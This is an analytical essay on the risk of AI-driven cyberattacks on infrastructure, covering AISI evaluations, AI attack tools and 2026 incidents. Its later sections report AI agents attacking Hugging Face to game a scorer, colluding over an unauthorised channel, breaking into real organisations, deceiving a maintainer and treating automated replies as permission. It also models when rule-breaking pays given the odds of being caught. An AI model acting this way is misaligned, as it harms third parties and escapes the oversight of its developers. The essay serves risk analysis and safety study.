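Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, told Wilson in November 2026 that the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but worse than most people realise. He is one of many security professionals who think AI leaders' worst-case scenarios distract from what states and criminals already do with AI.

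Lee does not think infrastructure is safe. In a translation of Wilson's article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he says hackers can use language models to read industrial equipment manuals and study past accidents. He also points out that much operational technology is poorly protected because it used to be so hard to attack. According to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, another Romanian account of the article, he agrees with Amodei that people will die, but for different reasons. He expects hackers to give an AI model what Russian groups learned from attacking Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, and then to attack on a larger scale.

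Lee rejects the idea of an all-powerful autonomous agent but accepts that AI could reach physical systems, which Amodei's dated forecast leaves out. His position therefore gives only partial support to anyone who wants to dismiss the whole subject.

The best figures for the view that people remain in charge come from Charl van der Walt's team at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, which tracks incidents where hackers steal data to sell or ransom. Wilson reports that the team counted roughly 1,500 incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of these hackers may have used AI tools, but the team found no automated attack run by AI.

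At that pace, 2026 would end with about 10,000 incidents, 41% more than 2025. Incidents grew by an average of about 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, so the projected rise is only slightly faster. Most of the increase came from growth in the number of active extortion groups, from 33 to 114, while incidents per group rose from about 45 to 62. Wilson attributes the growth to digitalisation, more professional criminals and cryptocurrencies, which made ransoms easier to collect.

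These figures show that extortion became a huge problem without autonomous AI. They are less useful for ruling out future autonomous attacks, or for measuring what states do, because a government that breaks into a power company and waits does not demand a ransom. They also stop in September. According to Enikos, in November the former National Security Agency hacker David Kennedy described an extortion attack in which more than 30 AI agents broke through a company's defences, stole its data and locked its files in 14 minutes. People launched that attack, but the agents seem to have carried out much of it.

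The NCSC's forecast is also mostly about misuse. In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the agency judged it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware would hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. British intelligence assessors use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. techUK reports the wording as "likely", which would mean a lower probability. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the forecast concerns hackers who want money, and their targets could include power stations, airports and hospitals.

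The headline of the NCSC's press release *Cyber chief* (2026), "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", sounds more dramatic than the forecast behind it. The forecast is about whether attackers will use AI, and includes very little about how much damage they will do. It would come true if a gang used partly AI-generated malware to lock one hospital's records, even if there were no power cuts.

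Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said that AI has not "invented new ways to attack us". He blamed organisations for doing "tech on the cheap" and leaving old weaknesses in place. *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* (Hakmeh, 2026) likewise finds that most attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that AI has transformed the speed and cost of attacks but not what they look like, and that moderately skilled attackers gain the most.

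Familiar attacks can still overwhelm a country if enough of them come at once. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year and classed 80 of them as nationally significant, about one every four or five days. If all 80 had happened in a single week, the agency and the firms that help victims recover would probably have had far too few people to respond, even if every attacker had used a stolen password.

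In Adevărul, former NCSC head Ciaran Martin describes the worst case he considers reasonable as an accidental attack that gets out of control, a more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya in which AI plays a part. Hospitals would turn ambulances away, shops could not take payments and schools could not pay their bills. He thinks the attack would probably not be fully automated.

In his example, people would start the attack and then lose control of it, so both people and AI would be sources of danger. To prepare for both, the British government is funding ordinary cyber defence and has committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

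Many of the same measures, such as backups, prompt software fixes and manual controls, would help against both a criminal gang and a runaway swarm, which weakens the complaint about distraction. The complaint is stronger against Amodei's main proposal, to slow down the leading AI companies. Doing so would not protect a water utility whose controllers are open to the internet, or take existing models away from the criminals who use them.

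*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites specialists who are more hopeful and argue that established security controls can manage hacking by AI agents. Lee told Wilson, "Can we win? Yes. Are we going to? No." He agrees that defence is possible but doubts that organisations will do what it requires.

### What past damages can prove

Halstead also argues that even the costliest cyberattacks, such as NotPetya, have done little damage by the standards of world history. RUSI's *AI and Cyber* draws a similar lesson from the history of predictions about cyberwar, in which people kept believing that a "big one" was imminent despite evidence to the contrary.

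Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thinks arguments from the past may make people feel safer than they are. Nobody has used systems like these before, so "there isn't a database for it", she told Transformer. She also warns against correcting failures only after they happen, since the first could be very bad. Her point is a good reason to be less certain, but it does not by itself make a catastrophe likely. Some of the factors that determined past damage, such as how quickly companies can rebuild their systems, also may not change when the attacker uses AI.

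The record of small damage so far is a poor guide to future attacks if attackers wanted to do more harm but lacked the skill, because AI can supply skill. Lack of skill does seem to have limited attacks on operational technology. These have usually taken specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning, and the makers of Stuxnet built a physical replica of Iran's centrifuge systems to test it on, according to Wilson. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the security company Claroty has since used AI to reproduce, in 28 minutes, about half a year's research on industrial cooling systems. Repeating a known result is easier than finding it for the first time, so an attacker facing unfamiliar equipment would probably save less time, but cutting months to weeks would still be a large change.

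If attackers already had the skill to do more harm and chose not to, it matters less that AI makes the skill easier to acquire. The most capable states seem to have held back in this way. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling advanced ways to exploit unknown software flaws. "We don't really see what they have, only what they use," he told Wilson. The NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. But a government's restraint can end when a war starts, so the record of peacetime damage would be a poor guide to a cyberwar between major powers, with or without AI.

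Even if few people want to carry out a devastating attack, AI could also greatly raise the risk by giving the ability to people who never had the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people are able to carry out such an attack and that one person in 100,000 would want to. If the wish is as common among skilled people as among everyone else, the expected number with both the wish and the ability is 0.1, so a long record without such an attack is unsurprising. If AI raised the number of able people to 10 million, about 100 would have both. If Schneier is right that training weeds out dangerous people, the starting number is below 0.1 and the increase is larger.

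That calculation assumes that AI provides everything the attack requires. AI help with breaking in would not be enough if the attacker still had to spend years gathering intelligence on particular power stations. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that an AI attacks for reasons of its own, and past human motives are no guide in that case.

The objectors' stronger explanation is that victims recover. NotPetya is a good test because its makers had considerable skill and wanted to hurt Ukraine, yet the country continued to govern and feed itself. This is fairly strong evidence that a society can survive a severe attack on its office networks. It is weaker evidence about an attack on the grid, because NotPetya did not cut off the electricity that Ukrainian companies needed to rebuild their systems.

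## How much of an attack AI can carry out without people

The full forecast depends on AI agents that can break into many networks and complete the attacks without human direction. Researchers have tested this premise more thoroughly than the others, but mostly on office networks and one network at a time.

### Attacks on a simulated company

The most informative public test is "The Last Ones", a cyber range that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to see whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish. The separate exercises on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% each test a single skill, while on the range a model must link the steps together across several machines and parts of the network.

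AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

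Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so some of the improvement between April and May could be luck. But finishing a 32-step attack even three times is impressive. If all the steps were equally difficult, a model would have to get each one right about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six. Near this level, a small gain in reliability on each step produces many more completed attacks.

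The range is easier to attack than a real company's network. AISI starts the model inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The network is small and has known weaknesses, nobody is watching it, and it lacks the defensive software that many companies run. The model also isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access, and says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

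Live defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If they had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of noticing the intruder and throwing it out at each step, a model that finished 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would finish about 12%. This assumes that defenders act as quickly as the model, but a fast attack may be over before anyone has read the first alert.

The test also understates what the models can do in one respect. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model run for longer.

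### How quickly the abilities are growing

AISI also tests models on self-contained hacking tasks, measuring each task's length by the time a human expert would take. It then estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the tasks would become nearly three times as long at the earlier rate and nearly six times as long at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

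At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about two years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5. It completed every task in the set that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt.

AISI nonetheless said it was too early to tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Two models are very few to fit a trend to, and only six tasks in the set were eight hours or longer, with the longest at 12 hours. Experts had timed themselves on few of these six, so some of the lengths are estimates. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results don't show how long a task must be before the model starts to fail.

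The earlier trend looks fairly solid. The estimated doubling time is 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). It would be wrong to treat any of these figures as a forecast.

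AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction or a fixed law, and success on self-contained tasks may not carry over to attacks on companies that actively defend themselves.

These results come from models whose developers can monitor users and cut them off. Open-weight models lag behind in hacking ability. AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and found a smaller one when it later tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the lag stays under ten months, anyone with suitable computers should be able to run something like the April version of Mythos Preview by early 2027.

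### What attackers have done with it

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

If human attention were the only constraint, hackers who had to do just 10% to 20% of the work could run five to ten times as many attacks. But the work left to people included deciding whom to attack and when to go further, as well as catching Claude's mistakes. Claude overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

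A year later, hackers no longer needed a state's resources to work this way. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program that coordinates several AI agents during a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the program's developer released it in July for authorised security testing, and that attackers had been using it since at least August. Their targets included finance, government, healthcare, telecommunications and energy. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they stole personal information on about 67,000 people.

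The operator types in a goal, and the agents turn it into tasks and carry them out. The FBI said some attackers went from choosing a target to having administrator-level access in under three hours, including the initial break-in, which AISI's range leaves out. But these were the faster cases, and the FBI said ARTEX was particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. The agents also generate a lot of activity that may trigger alerts, though the FBI is concerned that they work too quickly for defenders to organise a response.

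ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator chooses. On the attackers' machines that investigators examined, DeepSeek's cheaper models were the most common, partly because they readily complied when the user described the work as security testing. AISI's finding about open-weight models matters in practice because attackers already prefer models from outside the leading American companies.

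The alert gives less information about how often the attacks succeed. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that the FBI did not name any hospital or government department that attackers had breached with ARTEX. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but some may belong to legitimate testers. Amazon recorded the agents' activity on decoy computers and could not verify the agents' reports of success elsewhere. Claude produced false reports in 2025, so it seems wise not to accept such reports without verification.

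### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI sorts its models by how much damage their hacking abilities could do. Its highest level, Critical, covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also covers models that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it named Astra as the first model to do so. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

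This is a stronger claim than AISI's ranges can support, because it concerns well-defended targets. It is also OpenAI's judgement of its own product. The company has some commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, but the label also restricted what it could sell, so the judgement is hard to dismiss as marketing. A model could meet the definition of Critical without being able to manage hundreds of attacks together, because the definition describes what a model could do to a target.

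### Whether defenders can get there first

The same abilities help defenders find flaws in their own software. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI has a similar programme called Patch the Planet. On AISI's figures, the defenders' head start is likely to last only months.

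The PHP flaws of autumn 2026 are a good test of this approach, because defenders found them first and had time to prepare. PHP's maintainers had already known about the underlying problem for two years but had not treated it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The foundation responsible for PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

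AI made it possible to exploit the problem. In early August, researchers at the security firm Calif built working attacks using both AI and their own expertise, as The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* relays from WIRED. People had judged some of the weaknesses too complex to exploit. Researchers at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, found the flaws independently and said in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that an attack required a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". This matters well beyond PHP because programmers have left many old bugs unfixed, assuming nobody could exploit them.

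Calif, Wiz, OpenAI and others kept the discovery quiet for about two months while the maintainers prepared a fix for 21 October. But somebody leaked details on a forum the day before, and Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Within hours of the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare saw millions of attempts. It had switched on protection for its customers about nine hours earlier.

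Website owners were much slower. Nearly a week after the fix came out, about 11.2 million of the PHP services that report their version had it and 32.5 million did not, according to data from the research firm Censys in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Updates surged for two days and then fell sharply. The 32.5 million may be too high, because some suppliers fix the software without changing its version number. But the count also leaves out more than 60 million services that don't report a version.

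Even so, few confirmed breaches followed in the first weeks. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, each reported a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA did confirm that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, warned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that victims are often identified weeks or months later.

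Defenders found the flaws first and had a fix ready before most attackers knew about them, but they lost much of that advantage because so many owners didn't install the fix. AI can help find flaws and write fixes faster, but it does much less for a server that nobody maintains.

### What caused the November outages

Installing fixes quickly is also risky, and US officials blamed hurried updates for the outages of November 2026. If they were right, AI would have caused widespread disruption without an attack. The operators' accounts support this explanation for only one of the main outages.

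Microsoft's outage on 12 November began with a defect in a change that the company had started installing in July. The change spread gradually over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble, according to Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Then a routine switch sent extra traffic to the affected servers while about 14% of their capacity was out of service, and the extra load triggered the defect. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others, which then failed too. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point, and that Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

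The nationwide halt to US flights the next day started with a contractor replacing telephone-era copper lines with fibre at a site in Arkansas. Routers there and in Texas flooded the air traffic system with connection attempts. The Federal Aviation Administration said the flood affected 17 of its 22 main control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. On 15 November investigators still didn't know whether the equipment or its installation was at fault, but officials saw no sign of a cyberattack. The copper lines were being replaced because their supplier was due to discontinue them, not because of an urgent security flaw.

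JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug in on-premises hardware" and said the problem was unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The bank's statement is too vague to establish much, but it does not support the officials' explanation.

The exception is the National Security Agency, whose classified network had problems on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to work on fixing PHP. According to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*, the agency said only that the problems arose during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two statements are compatible, but nobody has published a technical account that would establish the cause.

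Clayton also broadened his explanation. He first emphasised that institutions were patching newly found flaws. On 18 November, he told Congress about "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). This explanation fits the operators' accounts better but is much less informative about AI. However, two unnamed people familiar with the matter told the news site Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages seemed to be linked to rapid patching, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). For Microsoft and the flight network, the detailed public accounts deserve more weight.

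That week's network outages may not have formed much of a pattern. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) that he had compared them with the previous 52 weeks and found they were up only "a little bit". Several famous organisations had serious failures close together, and people understandably looked for a common cause.

The people who maintain these systems are under pressure, however. Microsoft's November update addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Overworked staff may make mistakes on jobs unrelated to security, and an operator's report might never mention the workload. Defenders could reduce the load by choosing better which flaws to fix, but it is hard to know in advance which ones attackers will use. Of about 100,000 flaws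 that researchers published in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026).

### From one network to hundreds

Once inside, an AI can take over one small, undefended office network without human help. For the forecast to come true, the same thing would have to happen at hundreds of organisations, many of them well defended, at about the same time.

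*FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes the closest real case. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a Chinese group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. This is strong evidence that AI-assisted break-ins can happen in large numbers. But a human group ran the campaign, and a breach can mean anything from one stolen password to control of a whole network.

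Other large figures are counts of attempted attacks. Hackers also used ARTEX in the attempts on more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 environments, which followed a compromise of the product ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The FBI's statement, in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers to "attempted authentication", or trying to log in, though some news reports said the attackers had gained access to all of the environments. The millions of attacks on PHP led to few confirmed breaches in the first weeks. Software makes it easy to launch many attempts, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how many networks an attacker could control.

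An attacker who wanted to strike everywhere at once would also have to keep its early footholds while it acquired the rest. If each of 140 victims had only a 1% chance per day of discovering the intruder, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one did so on any given day. That victim could warn the others. But warnings can be slow. The FBI's alert about ARTEX came about three months after the first known attacks, so an attacker that needed only a few weeks might have enough time.

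Computing power is a further constraint. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for one attempt on its range. If an attack on each of 500 networks used that many, the total would be 50 billion. Amazon found attackers avoiding the cost by stealing customers' credentials for paid AI models and using them to search for more credentials. A state could pay for the tokens or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

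Madduluri's shortcut, attacking a supplier that many organisations share, would require fewer break-ins. The single failure behind Microsoft's outage disrupted hospitals, courts and government offices, and the Anderson Economic Group put the losses at about $7 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). That is within the range of estimates for NotPetya. But a supplier of that size has far better defences than the networks on AISI's range, and Microsoft restored its services within two days even though it first had to find an unfamiliar fault.

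No public test has yet measured whether AI agents can take and hold many defended networks at the same time without a person coordinating the attack. AISI is adding live defences to its ranges, which should show whether a model can beat one organisation that actively defends itself. Finding out what happens when hundreds of organisations defend themselves and warn one another would require a different kind of test.

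## Whether an AI would attack without being told to

An AI able to break into hundreds of networks would do so only if something led it to. That could be an order from a government or a criminal, who would have their own reasons for the attack. It is harder to determine whether an AI might attack without being told to.

### How an ordinary goal could lead to a break-in

The usual argument starts with goals that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose an AI agent is told to solve a very hard mathematical problem. More computing power would improve its chances, and so would money to pay for it or passwords to other people's machines. If somebody switches the agent off, it can't finish. An agent that plans well and has only this goal has some reason to acquire these things and to keep people from stopping it, even if its developers never made power or survival a goal. The same reasoning works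 for almost any other goal. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. The idea is central to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

But the agent may not have enough reason to break the rules. Let *p* be its chance of success if it keeps to them, *q* its chance with the extra resources it could get by breaking them, and *d* the chance that people catch and stop it first. If it cares only about success, it gains from breaking the rules only when *q* × (1 − *d*) is greater than *p*. An agent with a 95% chance of finishing a routine job within the rules has little to gain from stealing machines. Even if the machines guaranteed success, stealing them would improve its chances only if the risk of being stopped were below 5%. If the job is impossible within the rules, *p* is zero, and the agent gains from breaking them if doing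 so gives it any chance of success.

Developers can make cheating less attractive by monitoring agents more closely, which raises *d*. They can also train agents to give weight to something besides success, such as staying within their instructions. The argument is strongest when an agent has an impossible task, is weakly supervised and gives little weight to the rules. Several of the 2026 incidents began in roughly those conditions.

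### Why a break-in need not lead to a blackout

This gives an AI a reason to take control of computers, but not to destroy power stations. Computers need electricity, and the most capable models need a lot of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that these models "require massive data centers just to run them". Data centres have backup generators, but those run out of fuel. Over a longer period the AI would also need spare parts and technicians. An AI that wrecked the grid it ran on would therefore endanger its own survival, which, by this argument, it has a reason to protect.

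One reply is that an AI could cause damage as a side effect. This has already happened on a small scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents generated so much traffic on an internal software store that they caused an outage. An agent looking for passwords in a utility's network could also disrupt something there by accident. This seems the most plausible route in the near term, since it requires no wish to do harm. But accidents are unlikely to hit many utilities on the same day, and the agent would have no reason to obstruct the repairs.

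An AI might also threaten a blackout to stop people from shutting it down. To do that it would have to reveal itself, which would start a search for it, and governments might not believe the threat without a demonstration. The threat would be less credible if the blackout would also cut the AI's own power, but an AI running in one country could black out another without losing its supply. An AI's dependence on electricity is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that it would cause a worldwide collapse than to doubt that it would attack a single country.

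The last possibility is that the AI first builds its own power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them. It would then no longer need the public grid and might benefit from weakening the people who could interfere with it, which would make the argument about goals much stronger. But building all this would take years and be hard to hide, so this possibility gives little support to a forecast for 2027.

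These replies assume that the AI wants to keep running. If it could achieve its goal within an hour and cared about nothing after that, losing power the next day would not deter it. Even then, it would have no reason to cause a blackout unless that helped it achieve its goal.

### What the agents in the July attack were after

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not pay them. They read the reasoning that models write out as they work, which is useful evidence of motive but may leave out some of what drives a model's behaviour.

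OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one particular flaw and was told that other approaches would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way.

Many agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without the filters that normally block hacking.

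The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which Wijk and colleagues found was mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

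Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that appeared in the records of 100 agents, all of which joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
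| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting carefully, so the figures are approximate.

The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or passwords support the argument that different tasks lead to the same search for resources. The agents put less effort into keeping themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, to gather information for the others, and one passed its notes to a new agent with the same task. One reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because it had little chance of scoring. This behaviour is consistent with an agent that prioritises completing tasks over surviving. It also weakens the objection that an AI would not attack infrastructure it depends on, because an agent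 willing to end its own run might not be deterred by losing its electricity.

Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the attack still exposed a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. One agent had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

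That is encouraging, but it is only one agent. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, so Fortune's suggestion that the AI did not know it was hacking is hard to accept. Their ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message channel during the attack joined in, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is a large omission for a forecast about infrastructure.

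The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called this a "significant loss of control" (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). The incident does not meet the stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control. But OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and a more destructive swarm could have done a lot of damage in that time.

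### The other incidents of 2026

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The mistake explains how the models could reach real organisations, but it does not show whether they knew the targets were real, which matters a lot for judging motive.

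The incident closest to critical infrastructure involved the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal and accessed public and non-public files. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* dates the break-in to June and describes the intruder as a research agent. The portal doesn't run hospitals, and neither account mentions any disruption to care. They also don't explain the agent's motive, so the case is better evidence that agents enter government systems uninvited than of why they do it.

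Tribune Online also lists a May incident in which a Google Gemini model breached three companies, again after a configuration mistake. The incidents involved models from three developers, so one company's training methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs ran an experiment to put agents under pressure. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the experiment, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the set of problems, and made more than 200 attempts to reach its evaluation logs. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised it as a copy and found the real one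 again. Nobody had told the agents to hack anything, but they had been given an impossible task and forbidden to stop, which is close to the worst case in the calculation above.

Another OpenAI case is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. On 18 November the company disclosed that an agent whose context (the text it was working from) had been reset then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran the scripts, and no harm followed. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist hidden malicious instructions. One unexplained case is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers should not assume every harmful action will serve the assigned task.

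### Two tests by the AI Security Institute

Incidents don't show how common this behaviour is, because nobody counts all the times agents behaved well. AISI's tests give a better idea, since they record how many times the agents ran.

The first result came by accident in late July, when AISI was comparing two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

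Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The 19 actions were far from independent, since most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press a maintainer to approve the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, though it said several came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

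AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete their task. An error in the instructions led some of them to believe that they could only succeed by going outside the test. Others went outside it even though they had everything they needed to complete the task as intended, so the error explains only part of the behaviour. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it could not establish when they understood that their targets were real.

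The programmer Simon Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with open internet access and the filters off. He was more surprised by the set-up. He has a point about the precautions, but although the internet connection let the agents deceive a stranger, it doesn't explain why they did so.

AISI ran the second test in a simulation. It examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task. Such an attack plants hostile code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

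AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

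AISI says the test's main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. If the model thought nothing was real, the 29.2% rate in the test could be much higher than the real-world rate. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because earlier incidents were real.

By contrast, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. It also judged Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results could be correct, because Astra may behave better on ordinary work and still be more likely to attack when a cybersecurity task gives it a reason to. An average over ordinary work can hide a rare failure, and a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

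### Warning sign or careless security

Amodei treats the July attack as a warning about the agents themselves, whose next versions will be more capable. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators similarly called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one.

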